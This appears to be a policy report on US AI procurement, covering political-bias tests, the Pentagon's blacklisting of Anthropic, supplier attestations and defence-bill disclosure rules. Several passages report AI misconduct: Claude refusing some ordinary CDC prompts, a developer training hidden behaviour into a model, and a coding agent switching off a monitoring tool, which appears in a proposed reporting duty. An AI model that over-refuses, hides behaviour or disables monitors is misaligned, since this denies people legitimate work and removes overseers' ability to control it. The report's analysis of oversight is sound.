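Between the executive order and OMB's memo, two frontier developers published detailed tests of political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, released on 9 October 2025, describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. The questions on each topic range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in tone. A language model graded the answers for five faults, such as expressing a personal political opinion or covering only one side.

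OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less political bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any sign of such bias. The second figure is low partly because most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a hundred were political, for example, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

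Anthropic followed on 13 November with *Measuring political bias in Claude*. Its test uses pairs of prompts that ask for the same kind of help with opposing political positions, such as an essay for stricter gun laws and an essay against them. A model is even-handed if its two responses show similar effort and quality. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, had one of its Claude models grade the responses, and published the test so that others could run it.

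Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% and xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%. Anthropic's two models scored 95% and 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. The differences at the top are too small to matter. If each pair is treated as an independent trial, the standard error of the difference between a score of 95% and one of 94% is

√[(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.94 × 0.06) / 1,350] ≈ 0.009,

or 0.9 percentage points, which is almost as large as the gap itself. An agency could use this test to reject a model like Llama 4, but not to choose between the four leaders.

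The low score for Llama 4 raises doubts about relying on developers' own evidence. When Meta released the model in April 2025, it acknowledged that leading models had historically leaned left and announced improvements. It reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for an earlier model. Both companies' results could be correct, because refusing to answer and favouring one side are different faults. But M-26-04 lets vendors choose their own tests, so a vendor can choose the one on which its model does best.

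### Why the models changed

The dates make it hard to credit the purchasing rules with these improvements. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, only 15 days after the executive order, so nearly all the work on it must have been done before the order. Llama 4 came out more than three months before the order. Anthropic has trained character traits into Claude since the Claude 3 models of March 2024, and it described political even-handedness as one aim of that training.

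Public criticism had already changed at least one product, with no government contract involved. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings, which matches the behaviour of Google's Gemini in February 2024. Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people that same month, after widespread ridicule.

Developers could also see the direction of policy from an earlier order, signed by Trump in January 2025, that called for AI free of ideological bias. Companies had reasons unrelated to agency sales to stay on good terms with his administration, including export rules and regulation. Meta's announcement in April may reflect some of that pressure, in which case the government influenced the model through politics rather than procurement.

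Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave the federal rules as the reason for its test, and both tested their general models rather than a government version. The order may still have affected when they published or how much detail they gave. Anthropic's test may also have influenced OMB's guidance. M-26-04 gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a bias evaluation, and it appeared four weeks after Anthropic published a test of that kind.

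The rules have clearly produced paperwork, and they may have encouraged developers to publish their tests, but there is little sign so far that they changed the models. The final clause is too recent to have had much effect. Running the same paired prompts on models released before and after October 2026 would give a better answer. Even then, any improvement might have come from commercial demand, since banks and newspapers have their own reasons to avoid a partisan model.

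### Accuracy and political pressure

The argument for a neutrality requirement doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of DEI. Suppose an agency uses a model to summarise 50,000 public comments on a proposed firearms rule. If the model states one side's arguments less clearly, officials will get a distorted account of public opinion and may not notice. Taxpayers would have good reason to object whichever way the model leaned. The requirement that a model admit uncertainty would be useful in almost any public job, including medical and legal work. The order also leaves private customers free to buy whatever models they like.

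Deciding what counts as neutral is difficult. The order's definition of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. An analyst who asks for a summary of research on racial gaps in mortgage lending needs to know that some researchers use these concepts to explain the gaps and others do not. Leaving the concepts out would make the summary less accurate, but a hostile official might regard including them as ideological. The two principles can also conflict on settled questions, since a model that argued equally well that vaccines do and do not cause autism would be even-handed but not truthful.

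Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could use the phrase to reject a company whose model says things they dislike (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final wording still leaves officials some room to pressure vendors, though much less than the earlier drafts did.

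Vague terms can have this effect without any formal enforcement. If a vendor knows that an agency may suspend its product at any time for unpredictable reasons, it might make its model avoid subjects that could annoy whoever is in office. The same model may also serve private customers, who would then get more evasive answers because of a government's preferences. This would also be spillover, but of a kind that advocates of safety requirements would not want.

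GSA's final text is better on this point, and probably the best the agency could do under the order. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Will that the changes reflect how unworkable the original requirement was, "both technically and contractually". But "reasonable efforts" requires very little of a frontier developer that was already trying to make its models accurate.

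### Writing a clause for reliability or interpretability

Reliability should be easier to write into a contract than neutrality, because people with different politics can agree on what it means. An agency could require a model that assesses claims to give the same recommendation in at least 99 of 100 runs on the same claim, and to match experienced staff's decisions on at least 95% of a hidden set of past claims. Both the agency and the developer could check the results. A clause that required only reasonable efforts to make the model reliable would test the developer's conduct instead, and the developer could respond by describing its quality process.

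GSA's clause already allows the government to run automated assessments for truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", which is broad enough to include reliability, and to suspend a model that does badly. An agency could start testing models for reliability under its next contract. It would also need to build a benchmark and announce the pass mark before companies bid, so that the results affected who won.

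An interpretability requirement would be much harder to add. Interpretability, like neutrality, is hard to define, and the company that signs the contract often cannot provide it. An integrator can measure how reliably its claims assistant works, but it cannot examine the internals of a closed model that it accesses over the internet. The integrator would have to pass the requirement down to the frontier developer, which could refuse and lose only a small part of its revenue.

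## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

In February 2026 the frontier developer Anthropic refused a Pentagon contract term that would have removed two limits on how the military could use Claude. The government then tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and defence contractor. Advocates of safety requirements usually picture the opposite case, in which a buyer demands safeguards from a reluctant seller.

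### From contract to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon had also given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

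Anthropic supplied Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. Its usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which an AI system selects and attacks targets by itself. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform for three million staff, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to lift most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

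In a strategy dated 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department since September 2025), extended the demand to every supplier (Department of War, 2026). The department had 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into all its contracts for AI services. Hegseth also wanted vendors' newest models in service within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing models. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. A new board could waive any requirement not set by statute, and Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers". The strategy therefore made the lawful-use term compulsory and made it more likely that safety tests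 would be waived.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Amodei's concerns "understandable", but gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The designation would imply that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use, while invoking the Act would imply that it was essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

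The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that work with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no statutory basis for that ban. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

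### Whether Claude was reliable enough

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for this use, given how grave a mistake could be. He said the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing military expertise.

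A model can be good enough for one use and not for another. Suppose it misidentifies one vehicle in 200. An analyst who checks every alert might find it very helpful. If the same model controlled a weapon and nobody checked its identifications, some of its mistakes could kill civilians.

The developer is well placed to know about such failures, but a buyer does not have to take its word for them. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, quotes no error rate in her account of Amodei's emails, and her decision did not depend on whether he was right. The Pentagon could have tested his claim, since it already evaluated each new Claude model before approving it for use.

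Anthropic objected to surveillance partly because of reliability too, fearing that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. It also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully hold travel, telephone and purchase records on a million people in separate databases. No human staff could read them all, but a model could combine them into a profile of each person.

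Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in either use, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the two limits would have had little practical effect on the military. The department objected to a private company having the right to set them.

### Why the Pentagon saw a security risk

Michael set out the government's case in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box" that might contain hidden biases.

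The government had some evidence that Anthropic's restrictions could interfere with its work. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the January one to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. If his account is right, this was the government's most practical complaint, because an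 officer under attack cannot wait for a company to approve an exception.

Anthropic replied that it could not interfere with a model once the military had deployed it. The company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. In the California case, the government retreated from its claim about back doors. According to Lin, it also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

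The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted a different version of the argument in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas relied on Anthropic's own statements that it trains restrictions into Claude. The military needs new versions of Claude, and Anthropic shapes each of them. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

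Katsas's concern is reasonable, since a developer could train in a hidden behaviour that ordinary tests would miss. Because any developer could do this, a buyer with this worry has good reason to demand interpretability from all its suppliers, so that its own experts can look for hidden behaviour inside the models. A lawful-use term doesn't help, because a company can sign it without revealing anything about how its model works.

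### Two meanings of "controllable"

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should have the authority to direct, correct and stop Claude. A commander considers a model controllable if it carries out any lawful order and no outsider can interrupt it. Anthropic also expects a controllable model to stay within limits that its developer considers safe, even if a user wants to go further.

Suppose an officer tells a model to choose and attack targets by itself, and the model refuses. The officer would call this a loss of control, while the developer would say a safeguard had worked. They would probably agree that the model should stop when the officer tells it to, so an agency could require a stop control with little argument. Requiring only a "controllable" system would leave the rest unsettled. The contract would also need to specify who may give the model orders, who may change its behaviour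 and who may halt it.

Anthropic had already given up much of its own control over the government models, as Lin's description of its safeguards makes clear.

| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Follows Anthropic's principles and refuses some tasks | Tailored to national security users |
| Live monitoring | Detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
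| Usage policy | Standard restrictions | Fewer restrictions, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing |

The two disputed limits were in the usage policy. They were promises by the customer, so deleting them from the contract would not have changed the model.

### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and a different court reviewed each designation. Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Under the older law, a supply-chain risk is the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a company a saboteur. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps and that most of the civilian agencies had acted unlawfully in cutting Anthropic off. Finally, she found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for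 its public criticism.

The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on 25 September by two votes to one. The 2018 law it applied defines the risk more broadly, as the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, among other things. Katsas held that Anthropic's restrictions fit this definition whatever the company's motives. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" as covering only deceptive, subversive acts. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

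These rulings on the two statutes are compatible, and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. The courts disagree about why the government acted. In the passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas points out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and still won a Pentagon contract. The department acted only after the company refused the term. Lin replies, in effect, that the limits had also been in place for two years without problems, and that nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press.

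The dates fit both accounts, because Anthropic's final refusal was a public statement. Michael's memo is better evidence. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose further when it began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". A supplier who reads the memo will conclude that arguing in public worsens the consequences of refusing.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's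 favour in three major cases since 2018. Until the court decides, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain. Lawyers at the firm Blank Rome have told contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

### What other developers accepted

The Pentagon had little trouble finding other suppliers. In May 2026 it announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and describes the purpose as "lawful operational use". According to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), the department also wanted several vendors to avoid depending on one. Having several makes it easier to replace any company that objects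 to a contract term.

OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon suggests that a developer could agree to lawful use, giving up contractual limits, and still keep some technical safeguards. OpenAI announced the deal within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, and it had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon on a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, but he had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his opinion is weak evidence about how well the safeguard works.

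Some rivals had relaxed their published policies long before the strategy. OpenAI removed a blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025. The prospect of military sales may have influenced both companies, but the 2026 contract term came too late to have caused either change. The best-documented effect is on Anthropic, which gave up most of its remaining restrictions during the negotiations.

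The lawful-use term worked quickly because a company could comply by signing the contract and the Pentagon could verify compliance by reading it. In the formula for Δp, the change in a seller's chance of winning, the waiver rate and the test's error rate were both close to zero. The cost of the work was also near zero for a company with no objection to the uses. An interpretability requirement would be harder to meet and to check, with higher waiver rates, error rates and costs.

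### The price of refusing

Anthropic's finance chief forecast a loss of multiple billions of dollars for 2026. The company also told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50% to 100%. Some customers left. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract, for example, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

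At the company's third-quarter annual revenue rate of $68 billion, a loss of $3 billion would be only about 4%. These later results don't disprove the forecast, which assumed that the measures would stay in force. Lin suspended the measures before her court on 26 March, less than a month after Trump's order. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but the blacklisting is only one of many possible reasons.

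The D.C. Circuit had been less concerned about the financial harm to Anthropic. When it refused in April to suspend the other designation, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

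The threatened sanctions would cost Anthropic considerably more than losing the government as a customer. At a margin of 44%, losing all its government business would cost the company about $300 million a year, while losing $2 billion in total sales, a low reading of "multiple billions", would cost about $880 million.

Anthropic refused anyway. It told the court that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A developer that cares only about profit would probably have signed, unless it expected to gain as much from customers who admired the refusal.

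### Contract terms and research

The dispute changed contracts, but there is no sign that it changed research. The Pentagon was asking for permission, which a developer can grant without learning anything about its models. The dispute may have changed some products, if companies trained versions for the military that refuse fewer requests. Anthropic had done this with Claude Gov before the strategy. An evaluator could look for an effect on the other companies by giving the same military prompts to their models from before and after January 2026 and comparing how often they refuse.

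Hegseth's 30-day rule could affect developers' priorities more than the lawful-use term does. It rewards a company for delivering its newest model quickly and leaves less time to test a government version.

The Pentagon could have used Anthropic's objection to encourage research on reliability. For example, it could have agreed to keep the limit on autonomous weapons until a model made fewer than one error in 100,000 identifications in trials that the military designed. Anthropic and its rivals would have had a target, and the military would have had evidence of reliability before it relied on the system. If a contract permits every lawful use from the first day, developers can't win permission for more uses by making their models more reliable.

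### Who should decide what is lawful

The government's supporters argue that elected officials should decide how the military uses its equipment, within limits set by Congress and the courts, because voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. A commander who relied on models from five companies might have to follow five sets of company rules in the same operation. People who like Anthropic's two limits might strongly dislike the next company's. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which backs Trump's agenda, made a similar argument about Lin's ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He writes that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses".

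This argument is convincing on surveillance, where Anthropic was partly asking for stricter rules than Congress had passed. It is weaker on autonomous weapons, because knowing that the law permits a weapon doesn't help an officer judge whether the model inside it can distinguish a tank from a school bus. Officials need the developer's knowledge for that, even if the final decision is theirs.

Even if the government is right about who should decide, that alone does not justify punishing a company for declining to sell. Thayer himself accepts that a company may "decline its business". Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon could simply choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government answered that this would leave Claude inside contractors'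 products. Lin thought ordinary purchasing rules could deal with subcontractors, but Katsas accepted that checking every contractor's use of Claude would be slow and uncertain.

### Suppliers with doubts

An administration with different priorities could use the same method to demand safeguards. It could require in every AI contract that a person approve each strike, and turn away companies that refused. Many of the eight companies would probably sign that too. The effect of the government's buying power depends on what current officials want, and in early 2026 they wanted speed and fewer restrictions.

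The sanctions could do more lasting damage to safety by making suppliers less candid. Developers are often the first to learn where their models fail, and officials depend on them to report it. The civilian agencies' new contract clause, for example, relies on contractors to disclose changes that weaken a model's guardrails. A company that has seen how the government treated Anthropic may decide not to voice its doubts. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies, who were supporting Anthropic, told the California court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers, but nobody has measured such an effect.

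A supplier with an exceptional product may still speak freely. In April, while Anthropic was suing the government, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to use it. Companies that are easier to replace have more reason to stay quiet. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had "never raised" such concerns. Hegseth counted their silence in their favour, but it doesn't show that their models were more reliable than Claude.

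## Suppliers reporting on themselves: software security, city fact sheets and a defence bill

An agency that cannot rely on suppliers to volunteer bad news can require them to report it as a condition of sale. This takes the buyer little work, because officials collect statements from the seller and do not have to test the product. Federal agencies have tried it with software companies, and cities with AI vendors. Two senators now want the Pentagon to do the same with frontier developers.

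### A signature for secure software

In May 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to improve the security of the software they bought. OMB turned part of the order into a procurement requirement in September 2022, with memo M-22-18. Before using certain software, an agency had to obtain an attestation that the producer followed secure development practices. These practices came from a National Institute of Standards and Technology framework and included protecting the computers used to build the software and checking the code for known weaknesses. The White House did not approve a common form for the attestation until March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

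The form covered the company's methods, so it was only indirect evidence about the product. A careful company can still ship a payroll program with a serious flaw, and the agency did not have to examine the code.

Agencies could also ask for a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product, including those that other people wrote. If researchers find a flaw in a common component, an agency with these lists can quickly work out which of its programs contain it. The list doesn't make any component safer, but unlike a signature, it gives officials information they can act on and partly check against the software they received.

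On 23 January 2026 OMB's director, Russell Vought, rescinded M-22-18 and a companion memo. In the replacement memo, M-26-05, he criticised processes that "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments", as quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). He also argued that the old policy had kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had neglected insecure hardware. Each agency now sets its own requirements. It can choose whether to keep using the form and whether to ask for component lists, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026).

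The common form was therefore compulsory for less than two years. Suppliers had some warning, because the Trump administration had already dropped a plan to write the attestation into the main federal purchasing regulations. Many in the industry took that as a sign that the administration disliked the form, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

### Did suppliers write safer software?

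Steven Lipner, who cancelled Digital's VAX security kernel in 1990, now runs SAFECode, a software industry group. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner writes that SAFECode did not find the attestation "especially burdensome". It was mainly concerned that the form left out some of the framework's practices. Lipner adds that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the framework's requirements already and would produce the records as part of its normal work.

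Lipner disagrees with Vought about the burden, but his account also implies that the form changed little at well-run companies. Any improvement must have come from weaker suppliers, which could invest in security, give up federal sales, or sign the form without changing their practices. There seems to be no public evidence of how many took each course. A researcher could compare flaws in products the form covered with flaws in similar products it did not, but it would be hard to separate the form's effect from the pressure that attackers, insurers and private customers put on companies to improve security in the same years.

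A supplier that signed falsely did risk triple damages under the False Claims Act. Let C be the cost of complying, L the government's loss and d the chance of being caught. A seller that cares only about money will sign falsely if

C > 3·d·L

If compliance costs $1 million and the government's loss would be $5 million, complying is cheaper than lying once the chance of being caught exceeds one in 15, or about 7%. Legal fees and lost contracts would lower that threshold, while a lenient settlement would raise it.

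Throughout 2025 the Justice Department reached settlements with companies that had accepted cybersecurity terms in their contracts without doing the work needed to comply, according to the law firm Freshfields. Freshfields also says that companies which invested early gained a competitive edge in the defence market, but it advises on compliance and so has an interest in saying this. The settlements make it more plausible that some suppliers improved their security for fear of enforcement, but they concerned cybersecurity terms in general and are not evidence about the common form.

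Penalties for false statements work only if a court can decide whether a statement was true. If a company attests that it uses two-step logins on its build servers, a court can check whether it does. It would be much harder to prove that a company lied when it attested to "understanding" its model.

### Thirty-nine fact sheets

The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments formed in 2023, asks AI vendors to describe their own products. Its FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, performance and intended use. More than 300 public bodies use it. In practice, a vendor must complete a FactSheet to join the Coalition or sell to its members. The Coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable registry.

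In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 fact sheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers independently scored how much each sheet disclosed, using a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, and settled disagreements by discussion. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

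Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 sheets got the top score for this. On training data, 22 sheets got the lowest score, ten got the middle one, and only seven gave substantial information. One vendor wrote that its data was "collected with proprietary methods". Another mentioned "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed.

Twenty-one sheets contained no performance results. Eighteen of those listed a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no number. Other vendors gave a number without describing the test, and no vendor reported results on a public dataset. One vendor claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". If that means 18 correct answers out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%, whereas 1,800 out of 2,000 would narrow the range to about 89% to 91%. Even with the larger test, a buyer would need to know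 whether the questions resembled the ones its residents ask.

Some vendors answered the question about performance by describing business benefits. One reported that its product cut staff's report-writing time by 70% to 90%. A police department might care a lot about that, but it would also need to know how often the reports were wrong.

### Why vendors held back

Vendors had understandable reasons to disclose so little. Because the registry is public, several treated the sheet as an advertisement, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. They also worried that competitors could use public records laws to obtain whatever they told an agency. One vendor called the methods it would leave out "our edge".

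Other vendors did not have the information. Many had built their products on a frontier developer's model and could not see its training data or internal workings. Contractors later made the same objection to GSA's neutrality clause.

The Coalition mainly checks that sheets are complete, and leaves each government to judge whether the answers are accurate. Many governments lack the staff to do this and often rely instead on outside certificates of a company's general security practices, which reveal little about how its model behaves. Some buyers did not want technical detail. A finance specialist in a small city told the researchers "I don't care about the programming" and wanted to know only whether the product solved the problem.

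Agencies found the sheets more useful when they used them to start a conversation with vendors. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". An official could then ask who does the reviewing, how many cases they see and how often they overrule the model. A privacy specialist described a vendor that answered imperfectly but openly because it knew the agency was not trying to trap it. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the sheets for such conversations, alongside independent audits, pilots and tests, and advise the Coalition not to certify products on the basis of the sheets alone.

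The study measured disclosure rather than quality, so a vendor with a poor fact sheet may still have a good product. It also had no earlier versions of the products for comparison, so it cannot show whether filling in the form led any vendor to improve its product. All nine vendor interviewees worked at companies with 200 or fewer staff. Larger companies might disclose more because they have lawyers and testing teams, or less because they have more to lose.

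The results are still discouraging for advocates of disclosure. Several of the products, such as tools for reviewing building permits, probably have few customers outside government. These vendors had good reason to please public buyers, yet more than half gave no evidence that their products worked. I think the lack of consequences is more to blame than the wording of the questions, since vendors apparently lost little by giving empty answers.

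### The defence act for 2026

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act almost every year to set policy for the military. The act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) analyses the most important ones. The table also includes section 1512, whose deadline comes from the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

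| Section | What the Pentagon must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1061 | Tell Congress when it waives its review process for autonomous weapons | 30 days after each waiver |
| 1512 | Set a security policy for all its AI systems and report on current practice | Report by 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | Write security standards for AI and apply them to contractors | Progress update by 16 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Create a standard way to assess AI models, then assess its major systems | 1 June 2027, then 1 January 2028 |
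| 1535 | Form a committee on advanced AI and report its findings | Report by 31 January 2027 |

Section 1513 affects sellers most directly. The Pentagon must write standards against dangers such as insider threats, tampering and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. It must then amend its purchasing rules, or do something similar, so that the standards bind companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it. A developer that guards its model's weights better for the Pentagon would probably protect its other customers too, because they often use the same model. But the standards are meant to protect models from attackers, which doesn't ensure that the models are reliable.

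Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh these benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik and colleagues doubt that the Pentagon will weigh them evenly, because Hegseth's January strategy put speed first.

There is already some reason for doubt. The standards are supposed to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the Pentagon's scheme for contractors. Its second phase, due to start on 10 November 2026, would have required many contractors that had been assessing themselves to hire outside assessors. The Pentagon suspended that phase on 13 July.

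Section 1533 comes closer to requiring tests of the product. A team led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer must set performance standards and testing procedures, and the department must use them to assess its major AI systems. Congress set no minimum score. It also defined a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, and excluded systems still in research. The department would therefore have to assess a chatbot that drafts emails for 100,000 staff, but not necessarily a model that helps 40 analysts choose targets. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the excluded systems may be the riskiest.

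The timing is also a problem. Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of release, but the department has until January 2028 to complete its first assessments, and developers will have replaced their models several times by then. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. It is unclear whether anyone will coordinate that work with section 1533.

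Section 1061 is a modest but sensible provision. The Pentagon can still grant waivers, but it must give a written reason for each one, which Congress can question. If civilian agencies had to do the same whenever they waived a safety requirement, sellers could at least see how often it happened.

### What Congress may add for 2027

The House's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Pentagon. A vulnerability would include any systemic issue that could materially affect a mission, create a safety risk or lead to unauthorised behaviour, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. This definition is broad enough to cover an unreliable model as well as a hacked one. Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could all make protected reports,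 but Wiley found it unclear who would be required to report.

Protected reports from users could be more valuable than a vendor's own account. A sergeant who sees a model misread the same map symbol every day has no contract to lose by reporting it. With enough reports, officials could also notice when a vendor had not disclosed a fault.

In June a House member offered an amendment that would require an AI bill of materials describing every model in a system, including any underlying foundation model (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The Pentagon would then know whose model it was buying, information the cities' fact sheets often left out. But the House's version of the act would limit the contract clauses that apply to commercial products, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). Most frontier models are commercial products, so that change could make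 new conditions harder to impose. MeriTalk reports that the House committee's bill also includes a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

None of this was law in early December. The House and Senate each released a new version of the act on 8 December and still had differences to settle, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot of automated tools to protect data in AI systems.

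### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed much more demanding disclosures for frontier developers in the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The bill would give the defense secretary 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

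A covered company would have to describe its security practices and who has access to its model weights, and disclose thefts, sabotage and suspected security incidents. The most interesting duty for AI safety is to report when a model has evaded safeguards, acted autonomously without a prompt or behaved in other "concerning" ways. At least every 90 days, the company would have to certify that its information was still accurate and complete.

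A developer that discovered someone had copied its model weights would have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon. If it found instead that its coding agent had switched off a monitoring tool during an internal test, it would have seven days from discovering that the problem was material. The company would presumably decide for itself whether the problem was material, so a slow investigation could delay the report by weeks. GSA's civilian clause has the same two time limits but doesn't specifically mention evaded safeguards.

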